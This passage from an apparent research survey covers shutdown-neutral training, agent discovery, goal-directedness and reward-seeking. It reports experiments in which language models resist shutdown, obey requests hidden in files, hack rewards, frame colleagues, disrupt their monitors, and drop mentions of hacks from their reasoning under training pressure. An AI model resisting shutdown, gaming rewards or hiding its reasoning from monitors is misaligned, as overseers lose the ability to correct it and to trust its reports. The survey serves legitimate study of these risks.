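Thornley proved that, under further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it could pay one coin to reduce the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 10%. Paying would leave it with one coin fewer at every length, and it would ignore the change in probability, so it wouldn't pay. The same rule would make it plan poorly in some cases. If it learned that it would almost certainly shut down tonight, it would have no more reason than before to finish urgent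 work first.

To train agents this way, Thornley and colleagues reduce the reward for a run each time the agent repeats a length it has already chosen, so it learns to vary the length at random. They measure the result with two scores:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l), \qquad \text{Usefulness} = \sum_l P(l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C \mid l]}{\mathbb{E}^*[C \mid l]}.$$

$P(l)$ is the probability that the agent's run has length $l$, $C$ is the number of coins it collects, and $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average under the best policy for that length. With two possible lengths, neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent chooses each length half the time.

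In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this with very simple agents in a gridworld. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended it to neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gridworld agents reached a usefulness of about 0.74 in worlds they had not trained in. The language models then faced a new kind of choice, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Training cut Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, but afterward it almost never was. A probability of 0.30 is still far from the theory's prediction that the agent never pays.

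Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. Say an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 1,000 in a long one. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 500.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would collect 1,000. The neutral agent still has the highest possible usefulness, because it does as well as it can at each length. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

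Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows that catastrophic shutdown failures are hard to prevent. He draws a comparison with his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent that would rather keep running might likewise prefer to stop once someone asks, because the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous or because the agent cares what people want. As in the off-switch game, this works only if the agent gives enough weight to people's judgement or wishes. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect alignment and still care enough to heed an urgent warning of catastrophe.

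*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches. It treats the shutdown command as part of what a person tells a robot that is trying to satisfy that person's preferences, and it requires preferences about tasks to be independent of preferences about shutdown.

### Tests of language models

Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. The original instructions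 had told the models to finish the problems, so much of the resistance may have come from conflicting instructions.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) addressed another ambiguity, that a model may not know who sent the request. They inserted shutdown requests into records of coding and command-line work and gave seven models a way to check the sender's signature. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid unauthorised requests in files that the models read while working. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

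| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without check | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

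Without the check, the models most willing to obey their operator also tended to be the easiest for an outsider to stop. A request hidden in a file is not evidence of what the operator wants, so a model that obeys it as if it came from the operator doesn't make anyone safer.

When the models gave a reason for continuing, they most often said that the request might not be genuine, that the task came first or that the work was nearly finished. These explanations don't establish why a model continued, but they fit an agent that keeps running to finish its task better than one that values survival for its own sake. Doubt about the sender can't explain every case, because in recorded sessions with real developers, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine.

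## Finding the agent and its model of the world, from 2022

A developer who wants to know why a model kept working after a genuine shutdown request could draw a causal influence diagram of the situation, but would first have to decide which node is the agent's decision and which is its utility. The incentive tests assume these choices have already been made. From 2022, researchers looked for ways to identify the two nodes by experiment, and asked how much of the diagram a capable agent must already have learned.

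### One machine, two diagrams

The Q-learner, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, illustrates how much these choices matter. Carey credits the example to Paul Christiano. Suppose the small recommender from earlier is a Q-learner. After training, its Q-values are 0.6 expected clicks for the provocative post and 0.4 for the neutral one, so it shows the provocative post.

If the designer marks clicks as the utility, a path runs from the post through the user's opinion to the utility, so the graph allows an instrumental control incentive on opinion. But the designer could also mark the Q-value as the utility, since the system compares Q-values when it chooses a post. The system computes the Q-value from the current state and the post alone, before the user's opinion has changed. The changed opinion is then not on a path from the post to the utility, so it counts only as a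 by-product.

The Q-value is 0.6 only because opinions change, but a designer who used the second diagram would conclude that the system has no reason to change anyone's opinion. Carey warns that any harmful influence may be just as finely tuned to the objective under either description.

### A test by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to find the decisions and utilities in a system without assuming them. They defined an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

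The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. An experimenter changes how this world works, gives the mouse time to learn the change, and sees whether it chooses differently.

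| Change | Effect on the mouse's choice |
|---|---|
| The cheese is on the right only 10% of the time | Switches to left |
| The ice sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time | Switches to left |
| The ice changes, but the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese | None |
| The cheese moves, but the mouse's choice no longer affects its position | None |

When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means. It also stops responding to the cheese once its choice has no effect, so it was adapting its choice because of the consequences.

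The general algorithm tests every pair of variables. It varies the rule that governs one variable, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the rule that governs the other changes. It then repeats the test with links cut. If the rule for $V$ responds to changes in the rule for $W$ even when $W$ can't affect anything further, but stops responding when $V$ can't affect anything, the algorithm labels $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. It assigns decisions and utilities linked in this way to the same agent.

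Kenton and colleagues proved that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change, which requires them to know about it, and they must break ties in a fixed way so that they never switch without a reason. The experimenter must be able to set each variable's rule to anything. Only decisions may adapt for the sake of their consequences. Finally, each agent must be able to affect its own utility, and its decisions and utilities must be separate from other agents'. That last assumption excludes some important cases, such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot and a person share a utility and the algorithm treats them as a single agent.

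The answer also depends on whether the system includes the process that created it. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat behaves the same way, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Likewise, most policies produced by reinforcement learning would change only with retraining, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. This suits incentive analysis, which concerns what an objective favours, but it doesn't predict what the finished policy will do when its surroundings change.

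### What the experiments revealed about older diagrams

Christiano had raised a problem like the Q-learner in 2019, using a system with two parts. A critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. If a designer treats only the critic as an agent, with accurate prediction as its utility, the graphical test shows no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward. Kenton and colleagues agree that this conclusion is wrong. Their algorithm finds two agents with different utilities, so the single-agent tests do not apply. If the designer instead draws the whole system as one agent, without its internal parts, the test shows the expected incentives to influence the state and the reward.

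They also re-examined the repaired recommender, which earns reward for predicted clicks. Carey and colleagues had warned that the incentive to change opinions can return through the data used to train the prediction model, and the test for agents detects this. If posts began to affect people's opinions differently, the records of past users would change, which would change the predicted clicks and then the recommender's policy. The recommender therefore adapts to how it changes people, which suggests that it influences them in a goal-directed way.

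The standard diagram can't show this dependence because it has no arrows between the rules that govern its variables. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only if none of these rules, apart from the agents' decision rules, depends on another. They think this assumption is often reasonable, but it is still a substantial one for systems whose rewards come from models trained on human behaviour.

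The experiments can correct a badly labelled diagram, but even with ideal experiments, the result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the true utility is missing, the algorithm labels the direct causes of that utility as utilities instead. Carey adds that the method depends on which quantities the experimenter treats as rules and which as ordinary variables, and thinks this needs more research.

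### Degrees of goal-directedness

The test for agents gives a yes or no, but a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time seems somewhat goal-directed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scale called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

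MEG compares two predictions of what the system will do. One assumes that it chooses at random. The other assumes that it pursues a utility $U$ with some level of competence $\beta$, and is otherwise as random as possible:

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]\big)}.$$

At $\beta=0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes almost certain. For a single decision with $m$ options, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

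$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\pi_\beta(D\mid s)-\log\tfrac1m\right].$$

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on, and its utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is $\beta=\log 2$, which predicts this 80% rate. The average log-probability of the mouse's choice is −0.50 under this prediction and −0.69 under a random prediction, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because $\beta$ can be negative.

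If the utility is unknown, one can search a class of utilities for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a decision can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. Because of this result about instrumental goals, an observer doesn't have to wait years to find evidence of a long-term goal.

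A high score is evidence that an agent didn't perform well by chance, so scores depend on how hard the task is. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal agents in a small gridworld with a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the agents' scores for reaching it fell, because more policies would have done well.

But MEG depends only on what a system does in the conditions where someone observes it. If the rock could have been either of two sizes and is the size that blocks the pipe, it scores 0.69 for stopping water, the same as the perfect mouse. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals from accidental ones, but leave this to future work. They also warn against measuring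 a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text, because with a rich enough class of utilities, any deterministic system gets the maximum score for producing the actions it produces.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a different measure, designed to separate a model's willingness from its ability. It first estimates how well a model can perform individual skills, then calculates how well the model could do on a larger task if it used those skills fully. For example, if a model's skills would let it complete 80% of such tasks but it completes only 60%, it is rated as less than fully goal-directed. Across four main tasks, most of the models tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed. Incentive analysis assumes that an agent does everything it can for its objective, so these results are direct evidence that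 most of the tested models did not fit that assumption.

### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern odd cases, such as a mouse that a black hole will swallow whichever way it goes. Moving randomly gets the mouse there as well as any other movement would, so its MEG score is zero. That seems right for a measure of evidence, since the mouse's movements are no evidence of whether it wanted to reach the black hole.

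Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might be content to own the cheese and eat it tomorrow. All of these goals would lead to the same run through the maze. An experimenter could distinguish some of them with further tests but could never list them all. Goals are even harder to infer when other agents are present, since a mouse might move away from the cheese to bluff a second mouse that is watching. Causal games can represent this, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

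Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either. Different internal states can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This evidence is limited because the networks were linear, the tasks were artificial, and the classifiers were given only the raw weights, not what the networks computed as they ran.

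Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would rather study how agents behave in realistic simulations, but accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. The two groups disagree less than the title suggests, since MacDermott's group also says that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. For safety, it may be enough to know that a particular goal predicts how a system will behave in the situations that matter.

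In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) respond to these criticisms by combining behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text. It made more mistakes on larger and more maze-like grids, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference.

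In one version the model needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. An influence diagram based only on the instruction to reach the goal would not have predicted this behavior.

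The researchers then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The network identified about 70% of squares correctly and on average placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 58% would have been correct on the reconstructed one. Many failures may therefore come from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than a lack of motivation to reach the goal. Observing the model's behaviour alone could not have shown this.

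However, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed one, at about 87% against 82.5%. The reconstruction did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, but that also makes it easier for a move to count as correct. Editing the activations directly changed the model's moves only when the researchers edited all its layers at once, so they have not established that the model uses the map they found to choose its moves.

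### What a capable agent has to know

Researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous. Two theorems from Google DeepMind, which use the term in narrower senses, both show that if an agent performs well enough across enough situations, an observer can use the agent's choices alone to work out how its environment behaves.

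Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision and keeps choosing well after someone intervenes on its environment. They assume that it knows about each intervention and that the observer knows its utility. The umbrella example shows how the method works. An umbrella costs \$20 and heavy rain would ruin a \$500 suit, but the observer doesn't know the chance of rain. The observer tells the agent that with probability $m$ the weather will take its normal course, and that otherwise somebody will keep it dry. The agent should buy an umbrella when

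$$m \times \Pr(\text{rain}) \times 500 > 20.$$

If it starts buying at $m=0.4$, the chance of rain must be 20/(0.4 × 500), or 10%. The observer can then repeat the test after forcing down a barometer's needle. If the chance is still 10%, the barometer reading doesn't cause rain, even if low readings usually accompany rain.

Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of such interventions, this kind of questioning recovers the full causal graph and all the probabilities for everything that affects the utility. Rare exceptions include a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but not its average. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough to choose well under these interventions.

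The theorem covers only decisions that don't change the part of the environment that matters to the utility. It applies to buying an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, but not to a recommender that affects its users. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that do change their environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals with up to $n$ steps, and for each goal its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable.

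To read out the model, the observer gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose the observer doesn't know how often the mouse on the ice slips. The observer tells it to try going right 100 times from the middle square, and to bet beforehand on whether it will end up on the right at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The mouse shows its bet by its first move. If it ends up on the right 75% of the time, a competent mouse bets on "more" when $k$ is 74 and on "at most" when $k$ is 75. The observer learns the probability from the value of $k$ at which the bet changes.

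Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the observer's estimate. Richens and colleagues proved that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.75$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 8.7 points. An agent that can handle long tasks must therefore have learned a fairly accurate model, even if it often fails. In the paper's experiments, the method also worked on agents that badly violated the competence assumption.

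The bound is much weaker for rare events. If $P$ is one in a thousand, the same calculation with $\delta=0.1$ allows an error nearly five times as large as $P$. A generally competent agent may therefore have no information about a rare accident. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action don't need a world model, because even their optimal choices don't determine one.

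Later work goes beyond these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers environments that the agent can't fully see, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) covers decisions under uncertainty more broadly.

### What designers still have to supply

Designers often lack the causal graph that incentive analysis requires. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, reports that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, so designers can't simply use statistics instead. The theorems help somewhat, because they show that a capable agent's behaviour contains information about its environment that its designers may not have.

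However, designers want to find bad incentives before they train an agent, and an observer can recover the agent's model only once the agent is competent. The observer also has to test the agent under many interventions or goals, which may be impractical or dangerous outside a simulator.

The 2025 method doesn't produce an influence diagram either. It gives the probabilities of moving between complete states of the world, but a designer worried about manipulation needs a separate node for the user's opinion. Someone has to decide that opinions matter and choose how to measure them. No fixed graph suits some environments, and Carey suggests that a tree of possible events would describe those better.

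Both theorems also assume that the agent's goal is known. Richens and colleagues relate their result to two older problems. Planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a model. Their method finds a model from a policy and a goal. A designer who knows neither the agent's goal nor its model can't recover both from its behaviour without further assumptions. A drug-dealing mouse and a cheese-loving one could take the same path if they had different beliefs about what was at the end of it. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's internal model and its actual environment, and changes in the conditions it faces, strictly limit what an observer can infer about its goals.

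## Whether trained agents want what their reward favours, from 2022

In 2022 Alex Turner, who had proved some of the theorems on power-seeking, argued that it is usually wrong to assume that training produces agents that pursue their reward. On Turner's account, reward changes a network during training, and what the trained network seeks is a separate question. Many arguments about AI risk had relied on this assumption. If it reliably held, a developer could read an agent's goal off its reward function instead of inferring it from behaviour.

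### What reward does to a network

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In the simplest version, the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $R$, and its parameters $\theta$ then change by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and the last factor is the direction that makes $a$ more likely. The reward only sets the size of the change. The network doesn't have to receive $R$ as an input, predict it or represent it.

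In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press updates the robot's network. The network is processing information about rubbish and bins at those moments, so the updates strengthen the computations that recognise rubbish and move the arm towards it. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes the updates. It could press the button itself, but no earlier update has strengthened a tendency to press buttons.

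Textbook theorems show that some learning algorithms reach an optimal policy, but they typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Turner compares an agent that never tries a highly rewarded action to a person who never takes a drug they would find extremely rewarding. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly want other things.

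On this view, the totals of 6 and 4 points in the vase room predict which route training will tend to strengthen, but they don't show that the trained robot cares about points. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the dispute, adds that an agent with a training cut-off keeps choosing actions after deployment, but training no longer adjusts it to its reward. In people, learning and acting both continue throughout life.

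### How much pressure it takes

Other alignment researchers replied that training should eventually favour reward-seeking anyway, because it selects for policies that score higher. If a network understands its situation well, the policy "do whatever I expect to earn reward" scores higher than "try to do the task" wherever the grader makes mistakes.

The sensor cable in the vase room shows what divides the two sides. With the vase penalty in place, the detour earns 4 points and touching the cable earns 9. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot touches the cable, and suppose that a single parameter $z$ controls it through $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The average reward is $4+5p$, and the push that training gives to $z$ is proportional to

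$$\frac{d}{dz}(4+5p)=5p(1-p).$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, so training always pushes towards the cable. But the push shrinks from 1.25 when $p$ is one half to 0.000005 when $p$ is one in a million. A habit that starts at one in a million takes roughly 10,000 times as long to become common as one that starts at one in a hundred, and it never develops if the robot never touches the cable.

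Much therefore depends on what a network already does when reinforcement learning begins. A language model's pretraining data includes a great deal about reward and about AI systems that cheat. Turner accepted in 2025 that the original argument had overlooked this, and that reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward acquired in pretraining. Turner still expected that such training would not produce agents that seek reward above all else.

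The two sides also disagreed about agents that plan. Suppose training has taught an agent to seek raspberries, worth 1 point each, and a blueberry worth 100 points lies at the end of a maze. Turner argued that the agent might avoid the maze because it can foresee that getting the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, so it would collect fewer raspberries. Critics answered that an agent able to foresee this could also foresee the 100 points, and would go and get them.

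Whether the agent enters the maze depends on how it scores its plans. It enters if it uses predicted reward, but may stay out if it uses values learned from raspberries. Designers who adopt current-reward-function optimisation deliberately make an agent judge plans by its current reward function. In ordinary training nobody chooses how the agent scores plans, and it may learn some mixture of both methods.

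### Goals that fit the training

Experiments from 2022 produced agents that pursued something other than their reward, even though the reward function was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. The agents made this mistake less often if the coin had been in a random place in 2% of the training levels.

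In another of their games, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was always sensible. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

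Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind found a case that bears directly on Turner's claim. They trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, alongside a partner that knew the order, so the agent could do well by following it. They then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent could observe its own reward, so if it had been seeking reward it would have had good reason to stop following, but it followed the new partner and kept losing points.

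Gopher, DeepMind's large language model at the time, made a similar error. The prompt gave ten examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask about. When a problem had no unknown values, Gopher still asked a needless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

None of these agents was maximising reward in the new situation, but it is harder to say what each was pursuing. The CoinRun agents may have sought the end of the level or merely learned to run to the right. The game-playing agents knew nothing about how they were trained, whereas the most capable language models now know something about their own training.

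### Three motives with the same score

A hypothetical coding agent earns 1 point for each of ten tests its program passes. Every test in training is correct, so a working program earns 10. The agent might want its programs to work, or it might want a high score. It might also want to get through training and into use, because it would then have a chance to acquire computing power for a project of its own. In all three cases it would write the same working programs and earn 10 points each time, so no one could tell from the rewards which of these it wants.

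New situations can. The table shows what each agent would do in three of them.

| New situation | Wants working programs | Wants a high score | Wants computing power later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test is wrong: an honest program earns 9, and one with a special case for that test earns 10 | Writes the honest program | Adds the special case | Adds the special case if the score decides whether developers deploy it |
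| Developers offer 10 points for deleting a colleague's files, and will retrain any agent that accepts | Declines | Accepts | Declines, to avoid retraining |
| Nobody gives a score, and the agent has access to spare servers | Writes the honest program | Has no score to raise | Takes the servers |

The faulty test identifies only the agent that wants working programs, because the other two behave the same way. The offer distinguishes those two if they believe it. When nobody gives a score, the behaviour of the agent that wants a high score is hard to predict, because its motive gives it no reason to choose one action over another.

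If faulty tests also turn up during training, the agent that wants working programs scores lower than the others. With one faulty test in every 20 tasks, it averages 9.95 points against their 10. This small difference has no effect if the network never tries a special case.

### Which motives training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a general method. It treats a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, internal computations that influence the network's actions in some contexts. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. To assess a motive, one draws a causal graph from the agent's actions to the motive's influence after deployment, then asks whether an agent with that motive would act in ways that increase this influence.

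A motive can survive training if the outcome it aims at has the same cause as reward. Suppose a coding agent is motivated to get a high number in the log file where developers record its rewards. If it can edit the file, doing so satisfies the motive, but training doesn't strengthen the motive as a result, because the update uses the actual reward. If it can't edit the file, it has to pass the tests to get a high number, and training then strengthens the motive along with the skill. Whether training selects this motive therefore depends on what the agent can do.

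Several motives can fit the training equally well. Reward-seekers want reward itself, while schemers want influence after deployment to serve some later goal, like the agent that takes the servers. A network could also have a patchwork of narrow motives, such as passing tests when it is tested and flattering users when they rate it. A patchwork does poorly on unfamiliar tasks, so varied training makes it less likely. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each might be enough.

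Predicting an agent's motive depends on both how well a motive fits the reward and how readily it arises in training. The second factor depends on pretraining and on which solutions are simple or quick for a network to compute. Many different long-term goals could lead an agent to scheme, which makes scheming more likely. But a schemer has to work out each time that earning reward serves its goal, and this extra reasoning may put it at a disadvantage to an agent that just wants reward.

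The two parts combine roughly as in Bayesian updating. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, the motive developers intend is 100 times as likely as reward-seeking, and that the training favours reward-seeking by a factor of 20. The intended motive is still five times as likely after training. Nobody knows the real figures, so the method gives a list of candidate motives and reasons for and against each, but no reliable odds.

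Developers also select agents by testing them before release and changing their training if they dislike the results, so an agent that grabs reward at every opportunity may not survive. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that this model leaves out an agent's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motives. It also predicts that motives will change during use as agents gain memory and communicate with each other, much as culture has shaped what people want.

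### When cheating spreads

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks can make models behave worse on unrelated tests. They told models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through extra training documents. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the tricks worked. The misbehaviour spread less when the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable.

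Cheating earned the same reward under both sets of instructions, so the incentive to cheat was the same, but the models learned different things from doing it. This makes it hard to infer a model's motives from its reward function alone. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose using such instructions when better oversight would be too expensive or impossible. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the wider misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

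Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with public ones at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Their models wrote programs for competition problems and could cheat in three ways, including ending the program early with a code that signals success. The researchers gave some models a prompt that described the tricks and told the models not to use them. They first trained others on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as fake news articles and blog posts, that described the tricks.

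After reinforcement learning, the models took six tests of misbehaviour, including one where a model could frame a colleague and another where it could disrupt the system monitoring it. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers and counted only clear cases, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. For the models that learned about the tricks from a prompt, it shows some of the runs with the worst behaviour.

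| Model | Source of the tricks | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0 | 18 | 1 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4 | 27 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1 | 4 | 18 |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

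Cheating appeared consistently, but wider misbehaviour did not. The highest average in the table, 12.8%, comes mostly from the test for framing a colleague, which contributes 65 of the 77 percentage points that make it up. Part of the increase in misbehaviour for Olmo 7B may also be unrelated to cheating, because a version trained with no opportunity to cheat became slightly worse too. The increase for Olmo 32B was clearer.

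The documents also give some evidence of how cheating starts. Before reinforcement learning, the original models never cheated when the prompt didn't mention the tricks, but models trained on the documents did so very rarely. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models then learned to cheat reliably. This fits the calculation for the sensor cable, where training needs an initial tendency that it can strengthen. However, neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat after training on the documents, so exposure to the tricks was not enough.

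In two of the four models, reading the documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so reward can't explain that part of the effect. Anthropic had not seen this early increase in its own models.

Golechha and colleagues also tried six versions of the prompt on Olmo 7B, once each. The model learned to cheat under all of them, soonest when the prompt asked it to cheat and latest when the prompt told it not to. It framed colleagues and disrupted the monitor most often under prompts that allowed or requested cheating, the reverse of Anthropic's result. Golechha and colleagues describe their findings on this point as unclear, and one run per prompt is too few to settle it.

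Both studies measure what models do after they learn to cheat. A model that frames a colleague might want reward, might have learned to imitate the kind of character that cheats, or might have lost some of its earlier training in good behaviour. Counting bad answers doesn't distinguish these explanations. In Anthropic's study, changing the wording of the instructions affected the models' behaviour even though the reward stayed the same, which favours the idea that models learn something about what sort of behaviour people expect of them.

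### Reasoning that stops mentioning the shortcut

A more direct way to look for a model's motives is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, but training can make this evidence unreliable, as an accident at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces them. The run was small and contributed to no released model.

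During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with it became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, since $1.26\times 36.4/11.2\approx 4.1$. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

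Reasoning without the telltale words earned more reward, so training made it more likely. This is a simpler explanation than that the model wanted to conceal its cheating, although a model that understood the penalty and hid its intentions would produce the same figures. Either way, a developer who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking.

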